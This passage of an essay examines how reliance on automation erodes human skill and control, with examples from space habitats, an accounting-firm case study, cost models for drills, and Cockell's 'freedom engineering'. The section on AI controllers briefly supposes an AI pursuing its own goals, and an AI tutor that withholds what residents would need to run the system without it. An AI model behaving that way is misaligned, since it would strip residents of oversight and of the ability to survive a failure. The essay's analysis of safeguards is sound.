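In a habitat, lost skill does harm when the automation fails. Gradual disempowerment could happen while every AI system works as intended, so skill loss plays a smaller part in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They discuss it as "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over. For example, a teenager in a settlement might decide against an apprenticeship in water treatment because a robot is due in five years. The skill would then start to disappear before the robot arrived, making the settlement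 more dependent on the robot.

Skill loss is much more central to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Sahoo describes a causal chain that starts when information systems competing for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow, serious problems. Human deliberation then looks too slow, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. Officials lose practice at making those decisions and eventually cannot contest what the AI decides.

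Sahoo argues that the loss becomes permanent through a "capacity cascade". Each crisis uses up money and analysts that an institution needs for long-term planning. Once its expertise falls below a threshold, the institution would have to rebuild it by taking resources from AI systems that already do the work more cheaply. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach that threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they adopt safeguards such as formal ways to challenge decisions. These figures come from equations rather than observations of real institutions, so they illustrate the argument but can't be used to predict timing.

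An argument that depends on a single chain of steps also fails if any step is weak. The step from losing practice to being unable to contest decisions seems doubtful, because people can challenge work they could not do themselves. A patient can ask for a second opinion without knowing how to perform surgery. Contesting a decision takes some understanding and an independent adviser, which are easier to preserve than the full skill.

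Sahoo's chain may also start in the wrong place. It begins with capable people and working institutions, which decline as they delegate. If public judgement and institutions were weak before AI arrived, lost practice would explain less of the outcome, and weak institutions might delegate sooner and check less. Restoring the practice people had before AI would then not be enough.

Sahoo's remedies resemble refresher training for governments. Some major decisions would require human deliberation, even where AI was faster, because deliberation "atrophies through disuse". Institutions that plan for the long term would also have budgets that were protected even in a crisis. Sahoo accepts that this would be wasteful.

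### A firm that forgot how to do a task

Some direct evidence comes from an accounting firm, which is larger than a habitat crew but much smaller than a society. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines this firm, which is in northern Europe and had nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants seem to be the ones Lenharo mentions, although according to the study they had relied on their software for seven years, not the more than a decade that Lenharo gives.

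The task was to track how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. National tax rules and accounting rules treat this loss differently, and small mismatches can build up over years until they are hard to trace. In 2008 the firm bought software that did the calculations, filled in the tax forms and suggested answers to the tax office's questions. One accountant recalled simply copying and pasting those answers.

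The firm had taken some precautions. The accountants could view explanations of the software's calculations but rarely did. Managers made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but did not require the others to attend outside training and never tested their skills. The software made hardly any mistakes, so nobody saw a problem.

In 2015 managers decided to replace it with a general system that lacked these functions, mainly to simplify the firm's computing. The accountant most responsible for the subject left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask about errors in the accounts. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two sets of rules, because the staff had not known that the old software did this. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier to find the errors.

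The accountants then relearned the task by studying old records, working out the software's methods from its spreadsheets, reading the law and asking colleagues in other departments. Managers made training compulsory and had the staff write manuals. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people in 25 sessions. They discovered the skill loss by accident after it had happened and had no earlier test results for comparison. Two of the accountants had joined around when the software arrived and had never learned the finer points, so part of the "erosion" was skill they had never acquired. Evidence of this kind is scarce because organisations say little about what happens after they withdraw a system. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls the missing ability "capability debris" and warns that switching a system off does not restore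 that ability, but offers no measurements.

The firm recovered because its mistakes did their damage slowly and could be reversed. It also had outside help, including from the supplier of the software it had just dropped. An isolated settlement that made the same mistake with its carbon dioxide remover would have days instead of months to fix it, and perhaps no supplier to call.

### Why a careful manager stops the drills

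The firm's managers were complacent, but a manager who understood skill loss perfectly might also let it happen. Suppose a failure costs 1,000 if people cannot take over and nothing if they can. Drills cost 20 a year and raise the chance of a successful takeover from 40 to 90 per cent. The drills pay for themselves if

r × (q₁ − q₀) × L > D,

where r is the chance of a failure in a year, q₁ and q₀ are the chances of a successful takeover with and without drills, L is the loss and D is the yearly cost of the drills.

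Drills cost 20 a year and break even when the automation fails in 4 per cent of years. If it fails in 10 per cent of years, drills prevent an average loss of 50 a year, so the manager keeps them. If better automation reduces the rate to 1 per cent, drills prevent an average loss of only 5 a year, and the manager drops them.

| | 10% failure rate, no drills | 10%, with drills | 1%, with drills | 1%, no drills |
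|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of drills per year | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Expected losses per year | 60 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Total expected cost per year | 60 | 30 | 21 | 6 |
| Expected loss when a failure comes | 600 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Chance of at least one failed takeover in 50 years | 95% | 39% | 5% | 26% |

Better automation therefore lowers the total expected cost from 30 to 6 a year, but raises the expected loss in an actual failure from 100 to 600. A business can accept that, because over a century it would save 2,000 on drills and lose an extra 500 on average in failures. If a failure came early, the business could borrow money or claim on its insurance and keep operating.

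What a community saves in the good years is no use to it if everyone dies in the bad one. The calculation also put the loss at 1,000, which is only 50 years' worth of drills. At a 1 per cent failure rate, drills become worthwhile once the loss is above 4,000, or 200 years' worth. Most people would surely value the survival of everyone they live with more highly than that.

As in aviation, better automation can outweigh the loss of skill. The last row of the table shows that even without drills, the community is safer than it was with the old automation. Drills would still cut the remaining risk from 26 to 5 per cent, but a manager who compared the present only with the past would miss this. Few managers would learn it from experience, because at a 1 per cent annual failure rate, someone who cancelled the drills and left after five years would have a 95 per cent chance of never seeing a failure.

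### How economists model the fallback

Economists and management researchers have built fuller models of this choice. Gan and Gan consider an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human experts to find errors. In their worked example, replacing a basic checker with a much more informative one raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while the checker works. With the better checker, the organisation gives its experts no routine practice, and when the checker first fails they catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent under the basic checker.

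The decision-makers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so complacency is not the cause. They start retraining as soon as the checker fails, and within ten periods the gap shrinks to six percentage points. In a habitat, ten training periods could easily be longer than the time margin. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to have an effect and a tenth of the skill disappears in each period, an organisation has to begin with about 37 per cent more skill than it needs.

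One answer is to set a minimum level of skill instead of minimising the expected cost. In the same example, requiring that people can always catch at least half the errors adds nothing to total costs with less informative checkers and about 15 per cent with the best one. Nuclear regulators already have similar rules. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Operators also take a yearly operating test and practise specified emergencies. A settlement could write such a rule into its founding laws so that a manager could not cancel the drills after a few quiet years.

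*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) distinguishes an AI's capability (how good its work is) from its reliability (how often it works at all). Greater capability does not by itself change how often people have to step in, so a settlement whose AI became much more capable but broke down as often as before would have no reason to cut its drills. Greater reliability reduces the need for people, but it also affects how they learn. The paper assumes that people learn best alongside a system that mostly works and sometimes fails, so a firm may invest most in their skills when reliability is moderate.

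The model also includes workers who can change jobs. Firms that pay similar wages may compete by offering work that builds skill, especially to their better workers. Residents of an isolated settlement could not leave for another employer, so this incentive would disappear. Without it, the model's firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to gain. That might suit a settlement, because it would spread the skill among more people.

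Singh and colleagues describe two related models. Caosun and Aral find an "augmentation trap", in which adopting AI can lead to long-term skill loss even when the adopter plans ahead. Bastani and Cachon find that as AI grows more reliable, keeping people vigilant becomes so expensive that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI.

The models differ in why human skill is worth keeping. In Gan and Gan's model, human experts add information even while the checker works, so a better checker makes them less valuable in everyday operation. In Singh and colleagues' model, when workers cannot move, their skill matters only if the AI fails. In both models, an organisation can have sound reasons to let skill decline. But both describe organisations that carry on after a failure, and neither bases its rate of skill loss on measurements of a real workforce.

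### Whoever controls the air

Dependence on life support can also give some settlers power over others, even if the machines never fail. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues that settlers' close dependence on one another will give some of them strong means of control, while the usual protections against tyranny will be weak or missing. In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth* (2015), he adds that deadly surroundings will require safety rules and supervision that "may sharpen the instruments of tyranny". According to *Freedom Engineering* (2021), Ground Based Space Matters' account of one of his talks, someone who controls the oxygen can control a population merely by threatening to withhold it.

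Waller reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*. Unhappy settlers could not leave, and if they complained, others might see them as a danger to everyone's survival. Most settlements would also begin as missions with a commander or as company branches, neither of which elects its leaders.

These are predictions about places that do not yet exist. In a single shared cabin, anyone who cuts off the air will suffocate with everyone else. A threat to cut off the air works only if the person making it can seal off part of the habitat or has a separate supply, so the habitat's layout matters as much as its constitution.

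Cockell proposes a remedy he calls freedom engineering. Designers would provide many separate sources of oxygen, with different owners and different methods, including both greenhouses and machines. In the Space Settlement Progress interview *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he says that this overlaps largely, but not completely, with ordinary safety engineering. For example, cameras that monitor for structural damage make a habitat safer, but they also let the authorities watch the residents. He also suggests choosing residents by lot to attend meetings about oxygen production and publish reports on them.

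Ground Based Space Matters points out that a household oxygen machine gives little independence if one person controls the supply of a part it needs. The same is true if only one person can repair it. Cockell's plan therefore needs residents who can maintain the machines as well as own them.

### When the controller is an AI

A despot who wanted to cut off someone's air would need people to run the life-support plant, and those workers could refuse, go on strike or warn their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about police and soldiers, whose ability to refuse orders has limited what governments can do. If an AI ran the plant, whoever gave it orders would not need anyone else's cooperation. Reed (2019), in *Extraterrestrial dictatorship or democracy?*, expects algorithms and robots to produce the essentials of life in space, and expects their owners to exercise control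 through the design of these systems.

An AI also does not breathe, so an AI that had come to pursue its own goals would not face the limit on a despot who shares a cabin's air with everyone else.

But an AI could also protect residents. Its designers could build it to refuse any order to cut off a person's air, whoever gave it. That might be a better safeguard than a technician, who could be bribed or whose family could be threatened. It would work only if the AI kept refusing under pressure and a despot could not rewrite its software, so residents would need to know who could change the software and be able to see every change.

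A less dramatic danger seems more likely. The AI might recommend closing a greenhouse, limiting visitors or locking a door for safety reasons, and residents might agree because none of them could tell whether it was right. Cockell notes that settlers will find it hard to tell which rules their surroundings require and which are needless interference. People who had run the air supply by hand would be better able to argue about such rules, so manual skill would be useful even if the automation never failed.

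But if only four people could run the plant by hand, they would have much the same hold over the community that Cockell fears. Teaching more people would reduce both that danger and the risk of losing the skill altogether, which Henrich's model describes.

### Specialists, spare machines and AI teachers

People already depend on systems they cannot run. Few city residents could restart a power station, and Cockell accepts that many of them live in an "enormous urban life-support system". This is a good objection to the idea that everyone must be able to do everything. It is a weaker objection to the gradual disempowerment thesis, which depends on whether those who run the systems need the people who rely on them. A power station engineer needs bakers, doctors and taxpayers, and breathes the same air as they do. An AI operator would need electricity and spare parts, and other machines might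 supply both.

When a city's power grid fails, engineers from neighbouring cities can help restart it, but an isolated settlement has only its own specialists.

A second objection is that a spare machine might be a better backup than a person. A standby oxygen generator starts quickly and does not forget its training. Suppose it fails in 2 per cent of emergencies, while drilled residents fail in 10 per cent. The machine looks clearly better, but like an onboard AI it could fail along with the main system. If one emergency in five disables both machines at once, the standby fails in

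0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216,

or about 22 per cent of emergencies, and the residents are the better backup. The two are equal when about 8 per cent of emergencies disable both machines.

Using both the standby and the residents would be better still. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail in about 2 per cent of emergencies, even if a fifth of emergencies disabled the standby. The real figure would be higher, because bad air or a fire could harm the residents as well as the machine. Still, people usually fail for different reasons than machines do, so they are valuable even if they are less reliable. A settlement with a fixed budget might reasonably buy a simple standby with its own power first, then spend the rest on drills.

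Two copies of the same AI provide less protection than two different machines. The copies would share any software flaw, and anyone who gained control of one could probably gain control of the other. A mechanical valve with a handle would protect better against both problems.

The third objection is that AI could reteach people whatever they had forgotten. The accountants relearned their task in about two years without an AI teacher, and studies of AI tutors suggest that a well-designed one can help people learn. Reteaching might be enough for a slow fault, but it would not help in a fast one or when the teacher ran on the computers that had failed. An AI that taught people to run the system it controlled could also leave out what they would need to run it without the AI. Residents could reduce that risk by keeping a separate tutor on its own computer and checking its lessons on the real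 equipment.

A good AI tutor may be most useful before anything goes wrong, because it would make drills cheaper. In the earlier example, with a 1 per cent failure rate, drills prevented losses of 5 a year but cost 20. If a tutor cut the cost of drills to 4, the manager would have a reason to keep them.

### Running a system and deciding who runs it

People can lose the ability to operate a system without losing the power to decide who operates it, and the reverse is also possible.

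| | People can decide who runs the system | People cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| **People can run it** | A settlement that drills its residents and elects the managers of its air plant | Biosphere 2, whose residents tended the air every day while managers outside decided when to add oxygen |
| **People cannot run it** | The accounting firm, whose managers withdrew the software although the staff could not do its work | A settlement that depends on an AI that nobody inside can replace |

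Drills help residents keep their manual skills but do little to give them permission to use those skills. Voting rights can give residents authority without the skills. A council could have full legal authority over the air supply and still be afraid to use it, because switching off the controller would kill everyone. The accounting firm's managers could use their authority because the worst possible result was a set of wrong accounts.

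In a habitat, the right to dismiss the controller is worth little unless something else can take over within the time margin. Trained residents could do this, but so could a second supplier or an independent machine, so manual skill is not strictly necessary for people to stay in charge. However, the residents' own skill is the only one of these backups that nobody else can withdraw.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the same gap between authority and control in a whole society, where citizens might keep voting while AI systems wrote the laws, advised the politicians and carried out the decisions. They propose measuring it, for example by tracking what share of major company decisions AI systems make. They also say nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

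A settlement could test itself more directly by having residents chosen by lot order the AI controller, once a year, to hand over the air supply for a day. They would do this without consulting whoever owns or maintains the controller, and a simple alarm would end the exercise if carbon dioxide rose too far. Residents would learn that they had lost the power to decide if the software rejected the order, or that they had lost the skill to run the air supply themselves if it handed over and they had to stop early.
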